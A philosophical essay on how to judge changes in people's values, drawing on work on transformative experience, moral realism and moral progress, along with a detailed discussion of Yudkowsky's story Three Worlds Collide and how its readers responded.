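# When people's values change: moral progress, loss, or neither

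## What it means for values to change, and why the change is hard to judge

Value change is a change in what a person or society treats as worth wanting, protecting or honouring for its own sake. It can come from religious conversion, parenthood, emigration or a slow shift in public opinion about slavery or animals. Philosophers disagree about how to tell whether such a change is an improvement, a harm or neither, and much of the disagreement is about whose values to judge it by.

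The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Big Decisions* (2006), describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. When he eventually had a child, he became boring in just the way he had feared, and he was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the child and New Person after it. Old Person preferred not to have the preferences that parents have, which is a deeper objection than disliking broken nights. New Person has those preferences and seems to approve of having them.

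Whether he was right to have the child seems to depend on who answers, so it is fair that Ullmann-Margalit leaves the matter with a question, "Who is asking?" By Old Person's values he has become the kind of man he hoped never to be, while by New Person's values that worry was silly. Had he stayed childless, he would probably have kept his old values and thought himself lucky to escape. He would therefore approve of whichever choice he made, and that later approval gives him little help in choosing. The usual method of weighing costs and benefits does no better. According to the blog of Oxford University Press (2021), Ullmann-Margalit's diagnosis is that a person has to do the weighing with a current mindset, which the choice itself will alter.

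### Changing a value, and merely learning something

A belief is something a person takes to be true. A preference ranks one option above another, such as tea over coffee. A value is something a person treats as worth wanting, protecting or honouring for its own sake, and it usually outlasts any one choice. Someone who values honesty will for that reason prefer a blunt friend to a flattering one, and will probably also prefer losing a sale to misleading a customer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people generally construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a list of someone's preferences leaves out much of what they care about.

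Preferences can therefore change while values stay the same. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay on whether human values are malleable, gives the example of a person who wants a yellow box because they think it holds chocolates. When they learn that the box is empty, they lose interest in it. They like chocolate as much as before, and only their belief about the box has changed. Something similar can happen without any new fact about the outside world. Suppose a nurse turns down promotion for years without quite knowing why, until a colleague's question makes her see that she already cared more about sitting with patients than about rank.

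Anna, another of Ammann's examples, used to eat meat but stopped when she came to think that animals matter morally in their own right. Another woman, who had always cared about animal suffering, might stop after reading how farms treat pigs. Both change their diet, but only Anna changes what she cares about for its own sake, replacing an old value with a new one. Ammann also counts it as genuine change when a person who values courage comes to value compassion as well, or when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think that it rules out other kinds of deception too.

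The honesty example looks rather like the nurse's case, and the boundary here is blurry. Ammann draws it by asking whether the change could have gone another way. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may conclude that a state with a monopoly on force is the best protection against violence. The early feeling didn't determine which view the child would reach, so the adult's conviction is new. If only one outcome had been possible, the child would simply have developed a value that was already latent. The test is fairly clear in principle but hard to apply, because we can't rerun a life to see whether it would turn out differently.

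A sceptic can go further and hold that all apparent value change is really learning. Ammann considers the example of Garry, who aspires to love poetry and succeeds. Perhaps he wanted pleasure all along and has only found a new source of it. That may be true of some people like Garry. One way to check would be to offer him the same pleasure from something easier. If he would gladly give up the poems, the sceptic is right about him, but if he would feel a loss, he now cares about poetry itself. Ammann's main argument for genuine change is more general. People have limited minds, keep meeting situations they have never considered, and cannot already hold values about things they have no idea of. This is good evidence that people form new values, but weaker evidence that they discard old ones.

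Parenthood is hard to judge because it both teaches people and changes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* follows the philosopher L. A. Paul in separating experiences that teach a person what something is like from experiences that alter the person's core preferences and life goals. A first taste of Vegemite probably only teaches a person what it tastes like, while having a child, Paul's standard example, does both. If fatherhood had only taught the reluctant father what it is like, New Person would be the better judge of it because he knows more. But to the extent that fatherhood altered what he cares about, he is judging it by different values, and his extra knowledge does not settle whether he judges it better.

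### The missing standpoint

A standpoint is the set of values someone uses to judge a change in a person's values. It may be the set that person held before the change, the set they hold after it, or some third set. It is hard to find a third set with any authority over the other two.

In *What Will Be Best for Me?*, Baumann (2018) considers Simone, who must decide whether to have a child. He sets moral questions aside and asks only what is best for her. He considers her present preferences (P-0) irrelevant because she is choosing on behalf of her future self. If she has a child, she will acquire a set of preferences (P-c) by which having the child is far better than remaining childless. If she does not, she will acquire a set (P-n) by which remaining childless is far better. Baumann argues that Simone must use some set of preferences, since nobody can decide "from nowhere", but P-c and P-n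 give opposite answers, and he sees no higher criterion that would rank one above the other.

Baumann considers whether Simone could instead choose whichever life would satisfy her preferences more fully overall. For each possible Simone, this would mean assigning 0 to the state of affairs she least prefers and 1 to the one she most prefers, placing everything else in between, and combining the numbers into a score for her whole life. He doubts that there is any principled way of combining them. Each scale also depends on the range of options it covers, so a score of 0.8 for the mother could not be directly compared with 0.8 for the childless woman. He concludes that in many of the biggest decisions there is no better option for the person and no rational choice to make.

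That conclusion assumes that what is good for Simone is either the satisfaction of her preferences or her happiness. Someone who thinks that friendship or knowledge is good for a person whatever she wants has another basis for judging. Baumann replies that any plausible list of such goods would have to vary between kinds of people, so the two possible Simones would need different lists. This reply is somewhat convincing about having children, where it is hard to believe that one answer suits everybody, but less convincing about goods such as freedom from constant fear.

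The philosopher Richard Pettigrew tries to build a third standpoint from the others. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self temporarily making decisions for them all. The present self owes some weight to the values of future selves, because its decisions affect them, and perhaps some to those of past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. It can then be rational to adopt a child one does not currently want. Pettigrew concedes that these duties leave "a lot of wiggle room" about how much weight each self should get. In a close case the answer depends on the weights, and the present self sets them, so the decision again depends on the old standpoint.

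### One life, many generations, and other people's plans

A person whose values change can remember holding both the old values and the new ones. When values change between generations, there is often nobody who has held both. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) point out in *Moral progress*, a survey of the philosophical literature, that two hundred years ago millions of Chinese girls had bound feet, the US economy thrived on slavery and women could not vote. Some people changed their minds about these things, but many others never did, and their grandchildren grew up with different convictions. In a third kind of change, deliberate rewriting, another party chooses the new values and tries to instil them. Parents and missionaries have long tried this, and the survey also describes proposals to make people more trusting and cooperative with biomedical means such as the hormone oxytocin.

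Hanno Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, discusses the historical form of the puzzle. Someone born in imperial China would have been as convinced that foot-binding made sense as people now are that it is torture. Sauer argues that the two views are not evenly matched, because moral change, like change in science, often has a direction. People inside a society struggled and learned their way from one view to the other, and he knows of no society that gave up slavery and now wants it back. People in the past also disagreed with one another. When people say that the American South thought slavery was fine, they leave out the slaves and the other Southerners who wanted it abolished.

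This argument is persuasive about slavery, where the victims objected at the time, but less so about the reluctant father. He too has tried both lives and would not go back, but the disputed change in his values is what made him content. Anyone whose values were changed thoroughly enough would say the same. An appeal to people who have tried both works best when the experience has left their values roughly as they were.

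### Improvement, harm or neither

A change of values may be an improvement, a harm, or neither. Moral progress is an improvement in moral beliefs, values or practices, so it can happen without a change in values. For instance, murder rates in Europe began to fall steeply around 1450. According to Sauer and colleagues, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell suggest that this happened largely because states got better at keeping the peace, not because people became less inclined to kill each other. Some philosophers count any morally desirable change of this sort as moral progress. Buchanan and Powell count it only if people's moral capacities, such as moral reasoning or the ability to follow norms, helped cause it.

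"Neither" is the least familiar verdict, and it is ambiguous. The old and new values might be equally good, or there might be no common measure for comparing them. Adding a small bonus to one option can help distinguish these cases. If motherhood and childlessness were exactly equal for Simone, adding a free holiday to one ought to make it the better option, so if the holiday plainly would not settle the choice, the two were not equal.

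Which verdict is correct depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) begins with a weaker definition, that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them get the facts right, and notes that only some accounts add independence from human thought. Anti-realism is the view that moral claims depend in some way on the attitudes of those who make them, or that none is true. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into three positions. Noncognitivists hold that calling stealing wrong expresses disapproval and is neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that it is an assertion but always untrue, because nothing has the property of wrongness. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think they depend on us, as a diamond's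 price does, unlike its chemical composition.

If realism is right, there can be a standard outside both the old values and the new, and Anna, who gave up meat, may have discovered something as well as changed. If non-objectivists are right, the standard lies in somebody's attitudes, and we again have to ask whose. Error theorists have to deny that any change of values is a moral improvement, though they can agree that some changes leave people happier. But how we can judge a change depends only partly on which of these views is right. Even if moral facts hold whatever people think, everyone could be wrong about them, and there may be no moral fact about whether one man should become a dull and happy father. Anti-realists can also still talk of progress. Sauer and colleagues cite Philip Kitcher's proposal that moral norms improve as they get better at their function of overcoming failures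 of altruism. This proposal doesn't rely on moral facts of the realist's kind.

Philosophers and other writers have defended at least six views about how to judge a change of values. The first is that values improve as they come closer to the moral truth, or as they get better at solving the problems that morality exists to solve. The second is that people can judge a future only by the values they hold now, and that a future without those values is worse for lacking them. The third puts welfare first, so a change is judged by how well people's lives go afterwards, whatever they have come to value. The fourth is an endorsement test, based on whether the person who changes approves of the change beforehand, afterwards or under ideal conditions. The fifth is that the history of the change matters most, and new values are acceptable if the person reached them in an acceptable way, such as by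 reflection and without manipulation. The sixth is that a change can be for the better overall and still destroy something worth mourning.

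## Three Worlds Collide: a story about an offer to rewrite human values

People who hold any of these six views can test it on *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a short science-fiction novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality. In the story, a powerful alien species proposes to change human values and, in return, its own. Yudkowsky wrote it partly to illustrate his ideas about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. He published it in eight parts on a blog, where readers argued about each part as it came out. Many preferred the ending he seems to have meant as the worse one.

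### The Babyeaters

The story takes place about five hundred years from now, when humans have long been at peace. A research ship goes to study the remains of an exploding star and meets two alien ships that have come for the same reason. The opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, introduces the crystalline creatures that the crew call Babyeaters. A Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but about one of them. By the time they are eaten, the children can think and talk, and they run away and protest. The ship's engineer later works out that a child's brain survives in the parent's stomach for about a month, probably in great pain.

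The Babyeaters no longer need to eat their children. Their distant ancestors could not feed all their young, and tribes that culled them raised more survivors. Those tribes punished any parent who hid a child, and the emotions behind the punishment later became the basis of Babyeater honour and friendship. Their word for "good" literally means "to eat children". They later had the technology to limit themselves to one birth each, but chose not to because they regard the sacrifice as the central truth of life.

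The Babyeaters try to convert the humans by sending a long, carefully composed argument for eating children. One claim is that harsh selection speeds up evolution and so helps a species last. A crew member wonders whether the Babyeaters would accept a gentler form of selection instead. The ship's expert on aliens thinks not, because the Babyeaters were eating their children for millions of years before they had heard of evolution. So the disagreement is about values, and correcting the Babyeaters' beliefs would not end it.

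Most of the crew want to rescue the children, but they don't know what to do when the children grow up and want to eat their own babies. They can't accept wiping out the species, imprisoning it forever or leaving it alone. When the pilot suggests altering the Babyeaters' genes so that they have one child at a time, the expert objects that the altered Babyeaters would grow up loathing themselves. The best idea the crew come up with later is to alter the children's minds so that they never want to eat babies. So the crew are already willing to rewrite another species' values when they hear someone else's terms for rewriting their own.

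### The same argument, applied to humans

The third species, the Superhappies, think much faster than humans and have better technology. They have removed bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict from their lives. They feel the suffering of others as their own, and most of their ship's crew collapse when they learn about the Babyeater children. Human suffering distresses them too. Akon, who commands the human ship, wonders why human doctors only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger.

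Akon protests that humans chose to keep pain. Lady 3rd, the Superhappies' spokeswoman, replies, "That matters less to our values than to yours." She adds that human children made no such choice, and that a child in pain only wants it to stop, without thinking about what it means. The crew had reasoned the same way about the Babyeaters, whose adults approve of the practice while their children run from it. In both species, the adults hated the pain as children and came to accept it as they grew up. If the adults' later approval does not excuse the Babyeaters, it is hard to see how it could excuse the humans.

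The parallel is imperfect. Babyeater parents deliberately kill their children, who take weeks to die, whereas a human child with a broken finger usually gets comfort and recovers. Someone could consistently think that the first kind of suffering justifies changing a species and the second does not. But then the disagreement is about how much suffering is enough, and the Superhappies set a lower threshold than humans do. Humans might instead stand by human values. The ship's Confessor, whose job is to keep the crew sane, tells Akon that the aliens are not even asking the human question about what is right, an idea from Yudkowsky's own metaethics.

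Yudkowsky also makes it hard to side fully with the humans. Their society has legalised non-consensual sex, and Akon is amused that anyone ever minded. The Confessor, who is about five hundred years old, remembers that he and others of his generation nearly tried to overthrow the government over it, because they thought the future had gone wrong. He now believes that people his age should leave such decisions to the young. Even without alien influence, the values the crew want to protect have already moved a long way from those of most readers.

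### The terms of the offer

Lady 3rd proposes that each species move part of the way towards the others and receive something it values in exchange.

| Species | What it gives up | What it takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Children who become self-aware only after the age at which adults eat them |
| Humans | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Having extra infants and eating most of them shortly before they would become conscious; the Superhappies' version of love, apparently a sharing of thoughts during sex |
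| Superhappies | Their taste for simple pleasures, provided that their total pleasure does not fall much | The same eating of infants; more complex pleasures; art that humans enjoy; a sense of humour, though they still won't lie |

Under the offer, humans would eat only infants that had never been conscious. The Superhappies themselves see no merit in this, and include it to compensate the Babyeaters for giving up so much. Young Babyeaters would still run, scream and make simple objections, so the hunt would look much as it does now.

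Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to refuse, in which case her species will change them by force. She hopes humans will be more reasonable, but the crew's expert on aliens doubts that humans are free to decline. Akon still thinks the Superhappies are fair-minded, because they have offered humanity something, and his crew had not thought of offering the Babyeaters anything.

The Superhappies could also have changed only themselves. In *The Super Happy People*, the chapter that introduces them, Lady 3rd says that if they met a species whose circumstances prevented its "repair", they would stop sharing its pain and keep only an urge to relieve it. One reader took her to mean that her people would rather not make that change until every alternative had proved harder. The change would have spared the Superhappies much distress. But human children would still have been in pain, so it would have fully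 solved the problem only if the Superhappies' own distress was the whole problem.

### Two endings

In one ending, Akon tells Lady 3rd that he is inclined to accept. She then destroys the Babyeater ship, whose crew have turned her down. Within weeks, Superhappy ships arrive over Earth. By then a quarter of Akon's crew have killed themselves, and on Earth many parents have killed their children and themselves. Akon understands their fear but not their choice, since death seems to him a bigger change than the one they were trying to escape. He expects the survivors to regret these deaths more as they come to think like Superhappies, and to regret not having eaten the infants. He boards the ship in tears, and Yudkowsky closes with the words "And he lived happily ever after."

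Yudkowsky published the other ending on 5 February 2009, according to *Seq Rerun True Ending*, a page from a later group rereading of his posts. In this version the Confessor knocks Akon out and takes command. He admits that Akon was sane, but Akon was honest and would have kept his word. The crew have discovered that a ship's engine can blow up a star, which closes the routes connecting it to other stars. The aliens' only known route to the rest of humanity runs through Huygens, a system of fifteen billion people. The crew give three hours and forty-one minutes' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. The pilot sends humanity a last message, "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!", before the star explodes, killing the crew and most of the inhabitants.

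The human crew first planned to blow up the star where the three ships met. That would have protected every human except themselves, but it would also have cut the Superhappies off from the Babyeaters and left the Babyeater children to be eaten. Refusing the offer by destroying Huygens instead kills many people, but it still lets the Superhappies save the children.

Yudkowsky called acceptance the "Normal Ending" and refusal the "True Ending", borrowing the labels from visual novels, which are interactive stories that often have several endings. He had told readers that refusal would become the true ending only if one of them suggested it in time, and someone did. The label therefore does not mean that most readers agreed with refusal.

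### How readers split

Yudkowsky writes that the story was "widely popular and widely criticized". All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an unsigned essay on a wiki about storytelling, lists a preference for the accepted offer among the most common reactions, but this is one writer's impression, and nobody surveyed the readers. Because commenters were self-selected, their comments are useful for the arguments in them but not for estimating how many people held each view.

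The essay suggests that the Superhappies are so appealing that the refusal of their offer is unconvincing. They have friends, make new things and explore space, so they avoid a familiar objection to a life of pleasure, which imagines someone who spends it having the pleasure centres of their brain stimulated, with no friends and no interest in the outside world. This is a good reply to anyone who fears that the offer would make people content but inactive, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that the risk of heartbreak is part of loving a particular person.

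Readers of *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a blog post by the science-fiction writer Peter Watts, argued about which species was right. One reader thought the Babyeaters were simply wrong and had rationalised a practice whose suffering far outweighed its benefits. Weighing suffering against benefits in the same way also counts against the pain humans choose to keep, though much less heavily.

On Yudkowsky's blog, several people asked why being modified was worse than killing billions. One complained that Yudkowsky had asserted this without arguing for it. Another thought that resistance to the offer was partly status quo bias, since people already change greatly between the ages of five and twenty-five. On the other side, a reader pointed out that if there were trillions of humans, the suicides that followed acceptance might outnumber the deaths at Huygens. There was also a worry that the Superhappies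 might meet many more species, and that if every meeting ended in a compromise, nobody's original values would survive for long.

### Whether one change would force others

One reader who found the offer too attractive as written argued that Yudkowsky had left out its real danger. The Superhappies could not remove suffering from a human brain and leave the rest as it was. Their first attempt would probably leave people happy but insane, and the Superhappies would have to make further changes to stabilise them. To guide those changes, they would need a model of a sane human who never suffers. No such human has ever existed, so they would probably use their own psychology instead.

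For example, people who could no longer feel shame or guilt would lose some of what stops them from hurting others. The Superhappies would therefore have to weaken aggression as well, which might cause new problems that needed repair. The reader expected these repairs to continue until the result was much more Superhappy than human. The reader thought humans might keep more of what they had been if they made the changes themselves.

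This seems a serious worry about what the Superhappies would actually deliver, and the story gives it some support, since they admit that they are still trying to untangle human feelings about pain. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that they are poor at modelling minds they cannot have sex with. But the argument doesn't show that the repairs would never end, because each one might be smaller than the last. It also doesn't count against the offer exactly as Lady 3rd describes it. Another reader would have taken the deal if the rest of the human mind stayed intact.

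In his other replies, Yudkowsky mostly explains the aliens. When a reader asked why the Superhappies adopted some Babyeater values even after the Babyeaters had refused, he answered that they were "being nice". He had made them as nice as a species could be while remaining alien and opposed to human values, and he noted that some readers had come to agree with them. As far as the Superhappies can tell, they are offering a good trade. They have little attachment to their present selves or to individual choice, so they don't grasp what humans think they would lose. He also defended the attack on the Babyeater ship as reasonable from the Superhappies' point of view, since they had offered a compromise and the Babyeaters had refused it. He doesn't explain in these replies why humans should prefer billions of deaths to becoming more like the Superhappies.

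### Loss of pain, alien additions, coercion and the price of refusal

The offer combines several changes with a threat, and the only escape is a massacre, so it is hard to tell which of these a reader is reacting to. Changing one part at a time makes this easier.

Suppose the Superhappies wanted only to end pain. One reader proposed that they switch it off by default and let any adult switch it back on. Children would then never suffer without having agreed to it, and adults who valued pain could keep it. Someone who would accept this version objects to losing the choice rather than to a life without pain. Someone who would still refuse has a deeper objection, perhaps that a childhood without pain could not produce the same sort of adult.

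Readers did not treat all the offer's additions to human values alike. At least one said they wanted the Superhappies' version of love. Eating infants repels nearly everyone, but under the terms of the offer it has no conscious victim. One reader could find no value of their own that it violated, but would have blown up Huygens without hesitation if the infants had been conscious. Since nobody suffers, anything wrong with coming to enjoy the practice must lie in the new value itself or in the loss of the old disgust.

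The plan would be coercive even if every term were pleasant. One reader called it an order rather than a compromise, because the Superhappies could enforce whatever they liked. Another expected to object more to the change being sudden and coming from outside than to the final result. Someone with that view might have accepted the same values if humans had reached them gradually over five centuries. But the Confessor's generation lived through a gradual, human-made change, and some of them still wanted to stop it by force.

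The consequences of refusing the offer affect whether to accept it, but they don't make the offer itself any better. One reader would have turned it down if it had come as a gift, but could not prefer the deaths of fifteen billion people to it. This is consistent, because a change can be bad and still be much less bad than the only way to avoid it. Refusal involves coercion too. The crew never ask the people of Huygens whether they would rather die or live without pain, and when their president demands nine hours to finish the evacuation, her own Confessor makes her unconscious.

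## Progress as coming closer to moral truth or solving moral problems

The Babyeaters have thought about their values for a very long time and fully approve of them. A moral realist can reply that their approval doesn't show that they are right. If eating children who beg for their lives is wrong whatever anyone thinks, a whole species can be mistaken, and giving up the practice would be progress even if every adult hated the change. Realists also have to accept that some of the values humans are now proudest of may be errors, and that a future without them could be better by a standard that hardly anyone alive accepts.

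This view can explain how a lone reformer could be right. For a realist, someone who condemned slavery in ancient Rome was right even before others agreed. Realists differ about how people discover moral truths. The writer C. S. Lewis appealed to a moral law that he found in all the great traditions, whereas many philosophers think people grasp basic moral truths through reason, much as they grasp mathematical ones. Either way, realists need evidence that people have come closer to the truth and have not just changed their minds.

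### The worldwide liberal trend

The American philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, looks for this evidence in history. He argues that societies all over the world have been moving towards liberalism, by which he means the broad moral outlook that people are moral equals, that each person's dignity deserves respect, and that needless violence and coercion are wrong. Aristotle described capturing slaves as a kind of hunting or war, but every country has now outlawed slavery. Courts once tortured suspected witches until they named others. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half were when Huemer wrote.

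Huemer thinks this trend needs explaining because the changes fit together, have run in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Genetic change is far too slow to explain it. Explicit racism was respectable in the United States until the 1960s, and it did not decline after that because racists had fewer children. Huemer is also not satisfied with a separate cause for each change. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but that would not explain why people also turned against torture and conquest.

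Huemer's own explanation is that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, though emotion, upbringing and evolved bias usually get in the way. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice an error, but they rarely see far beyond it. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century that the state should tolerate other religions but not atheists, and it took later generations to go further. Huemer expects such reformers to prevail in the long run, and their small corrections to add up over centuries, because they reason better than their opponents and because reflective people tend to hold influential positions.

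Huemer's case is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to have great moral insight, but his claim about influence is doubtful. In the same paper, he points out that the rich and secure aristocrats of the past oppressed everybody else. People with power often have the most to lose from reform. Part of the trend may also have little to do with values. Huemer counts the long fall in European murder rates as evidence, but the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose work on violence he cites, attributes much of that fall to stronger states.

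Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that there has been a liberal trend, with terrible interruptions such as Nazi Germany, but denies that it is much of a coincidence, because the changes influenced one another. Slavery has tended to be a racist practice, so opposition to one fed opposition to the other, and American campaigners for racial and sexual equality influenced each other with their appeals to rights. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, after a war that had affected most of them. If societies copied and pressured each other, and bargained over what to agree on, their agreement is weaker evidence of a truth that each found independently.

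Growing wealth is another possible cause. Huemer dismisses it partly because of those illiberal aristocrats. But in *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that a trait can vary with the wealth of a society without varying with the wealth of the people in it. Rich societies have much lower birth rates than poor ones, for instance, although rich people may have about as many children as their poorer neighbours. Hanson concludes that rising wealth fits the data on values much better than slow learning of moral truth. A realist could accept the role of wealth and add that it buys schooling, safety and time to think, which help people see what is right. Astronomy also depends on expensive telescopes, and that is no reason to doubt its findings. The trend is what one would expect on either account, so it does little to show which is correct.

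### Widening concern and Parfit's convergence

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, suggests that Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle* revived interest in moral progress. Singer sees such progress mainly as recognising that more beings deserve moral concern. He argues that people who have to justify themselves to their neighbours cannot just say that something suits them, but must give reasons that would hold whoever they were. Once they accept that their own interests count for no more than a neighbour's, they will find it hard to explain why a neighbour's should count for more than a foreigner's, or why an animal's pain should not count at all.

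Each widening of moral concern relies on the claim that insiders and outsiders do not differ in any morally relevant way. Huemer observes that logic alone does not establish this claim, and he thinks people see its truth by intuition. Hopster thinks much of the widening comes from the ordinary wish to be consistent. He borrows the example of a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat. When a friend asks what the difference is, the owner has to find one or change a view. The wish to be consistent explains why argument changes people's views, but not why it widens their concern. The owner could also become consistent by no longer objecting to dog fighting, and Hopster agrees that societies have sometimes narrowed their concern.

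The British philosopher Derek Parfit hoped that reasoning would eventually lead people to agree about morality. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argues that three rival traditions, in their best forms, lead to the same principles. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit compares them to climbers going up the same mountain on different sides. He also predicts, more broadly, that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if everyone knew the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and was free from distorting influences.

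Parfit does not think this agreement would make the beliefs true, but he would find its absence alarming, because if people still disagreed deeply in ideal conditions, it would be hard to believe that any of them could recognise moral truths. Nobody has met those conditions, and he expects agreement because he thinks present disagreements come largely from factual mistakes, self-interest and confused concepts. Believers in convergence might call any influence "distorting" if it leads to a view they reject, which would make the prediction impossible to refute. Humans might also agree only because they share a human nature. Similarly, Babyeaters who met all of Parfit's conditions might agree with one another just as fully and still want to eat their children.

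### Progress without an independent truth

The British philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks of moral progress as getting away from problems rather than approaching a final truth. Medicine progresses in a similar way, since doctors can find out what is making people ill and look for something that helps without a picture of perfect health. In Kitcher's earlier work, the original problem was that early humans in small groups had limited concern for each other. Amanda Roth, who draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey, also treats ethical progress as solving problems.

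On this kind of view, change begins when a practice stops working for somebody, who complains, resists or cannot live by it. People then work out what is wrong, which may differ from the first complaint. They propose a change, try it and see whether the problem goes away without a worse one replacing it. The trial may show that they misunderstood the problem, in which case they start again. None of these steps requires anyone to compare the practice with a moral truth independent of human needs and attitudes.

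People need a way of telling which complaints deserve an answer, since slaveholders also complained about losing their slaves. Kitcher's later view, democratic contractualism, appeals to an ideal conversation in which everyone affected takes part, knows the relevant facts and looks for an outcome the others can live with. As Nickel (2025) explains it in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, a set of values improves as it becomes more widely acceptable to dissidents in such a conversation. Slaveholders' demands would probably be rejected there. But the conversation starts from the assumption that everyone should get an equal hearing, which a slaveholder would not accept. Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, raises the related objection that problem-solving accounts describe our ancestors as applying liberal values and overlook the other values that people sacrifice in doing so.

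In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell work from the bottom up, listing several kinds of improvement rather than relying on one measure. People may follow sound moral rules more often, reason better about them, or gain better moral concepts and a better understanding of the virtues. They may come to condemn something they used to allow, such as rape within marriage, or stop condemning something harmless, such as lending money at interest. They may also recognise the moral standing of people or animals they had ignored. The list is useful because a society can improve in one way and get worse in another. Many countries now give animals more moral weight in principle than they did a century ago, but raise far more of them in factory farms. However, nearly every entry contains the word "better" or something like it, so the list doesn't explain what makes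 a change an improvement.

### What improved when slavery ended

Huemer argues that slavery ended because it was unjust. In his view, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so people would probably come to recognize that slavery is seriously unjust. People also tend to abolish what they see as seriously unjust, so they would probably abolish slavery. On this account, beliefs improved first and laws followed, but slavery had wronged its victims all along, even where no free person thought so.

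In the case of slavery, the problem-solving view of moral progress starts with the enslaved people, who fled, rebelled and objected, and with the slaveholders, who could ignore them. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that appeals to the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated, did little to overcome the biases that racism and inequality had produced in the United States. She puts more weight on practical trials. *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with free labour after slavery, while the freed people fought over its terms. In Jamaica, many of them left the sugar estates to farm their own plots. Sugar output fell and planters called the experiment a failure, although the freed people were still working, now for themselves. Whether free labour had solved the problem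 therefore depended on whether it was judged by the planters' aims or the freed people's. Anderson thinks that people are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret such trials.

The timing of abolition fits the problem-solving account fairly well. Hopster cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that people had questioned the morality of slavery well before the abolition movement gained strength, and that campaigners succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. A realist can rightly answer that people often know something is wrong long before they can bring themselves to give it up, but then the step from seeing an injustice to abolishing it depends heavily on economics.

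Abolition may also have been less probable than Huemer thinks. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, interviewed the historian Christopher Leslie Brown about why many civilisations questioned slavery but only eighteenth-century Britain produced a lasting campaign against it. If abolition had been bound to happen, one would expect several such campaigns. But persuasion was not the only way to end slavery. Heng, citing Anderson's research, notes that Haiti ended it much earlier than many Western countries, when the enslaved people freed themselves by revolt. With only one history to study, nobody can say with much confidence how likely abolition was. If it was a lucky accident, Huemer's explanation fails, but abolition could still have been progress, because people can discover a truth or solve a problem by luck.

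Suppose a society's rulers found a way to make its slaves love their condition. A realist can say that the injustice remains, but a problem-solver who counted only actual complaints would have to call this a solution. Kitcher can ask instead what the slaves would say if they knew what the rulers had done and could imagine other lives. But if the rulers were thorough enough, the slaves might still approve. He would then have to appeal to something beyond their present attitudes, perhaps to what they would have wanted without the interference. That begins to look like a standard outside the values of the people concerned.

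### The debunking argument

Any society can describe its own values as a truth that others have missed. Huemer accepts that most people now condemn slavery because their culture taught them to, and that most of them would have accepted it in the American South two hundred years ago. He compares this with the age of the Earth. Most people believe the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because experts say so, and the experts of earlier centuries would have told them something false. They still know its age, because modern science is a reliable way of finding out. He argues that people can likewise learn moral truths from a culture that reached them by a reliable process. But the Babyeaters could also credit their values to a long line of wise reformers. Geologists can check a date by several independent methods, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in ethics.

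In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street raises a deeper doubt with a debunking argument, which traces beliefs to causes that have nothing to do with whether they are true. Natural selection favoured ancestors who protected their children, returned favours and shunned those who harmed them, so it shaped the feelings from which people's considered values grew. Human morality would presumably have been very different if humans had evolved more like lions. Males would often feel that they ought to kill another male's young, and the mothers would not hold it against them.

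Street asks realists how this history is related to moral truth. If there is no relation, expecting evolved values to be true is like letting wind and tide carry a boat and expecting to land in Bermuda. She thinks careful reflection doesn't help, because people can only test their values against other values with the same doubtful origin. A realist might say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better: people who feel they ought to care for their children will leave more descendants whether or not the feeling is correct.

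*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. David Enoch and some other realists do without that idea. They argue that if survival is at least somewhat good, and evolution pushed people to value whatever helped them survive, then people's values will often be near the truth anyway. This assumes that survival is good, which is one of the evolved beliefs in doubt. Enoch's defenders can reply that all knowledge has this problem, since nobody can show that their senses are reliable without using them. That seems a fair defence for people who already trust their moral beliefs, though a Babyeater could defend its own moral beliefs in the same way.

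Huemer replies that evolution would lead us to expect loyalty to one's group and a readiness to fight others for land, and that liberal values go against both. If those older attitudes are discredited by their origins, people have more reason to trust the values that replaced them. This shows that reflection can take people far from the attitudes they evolved with, but it could have taken them in the wrong direction. Concern for strangers may just be evolved concern for kin, extended by a wish to be consistent.

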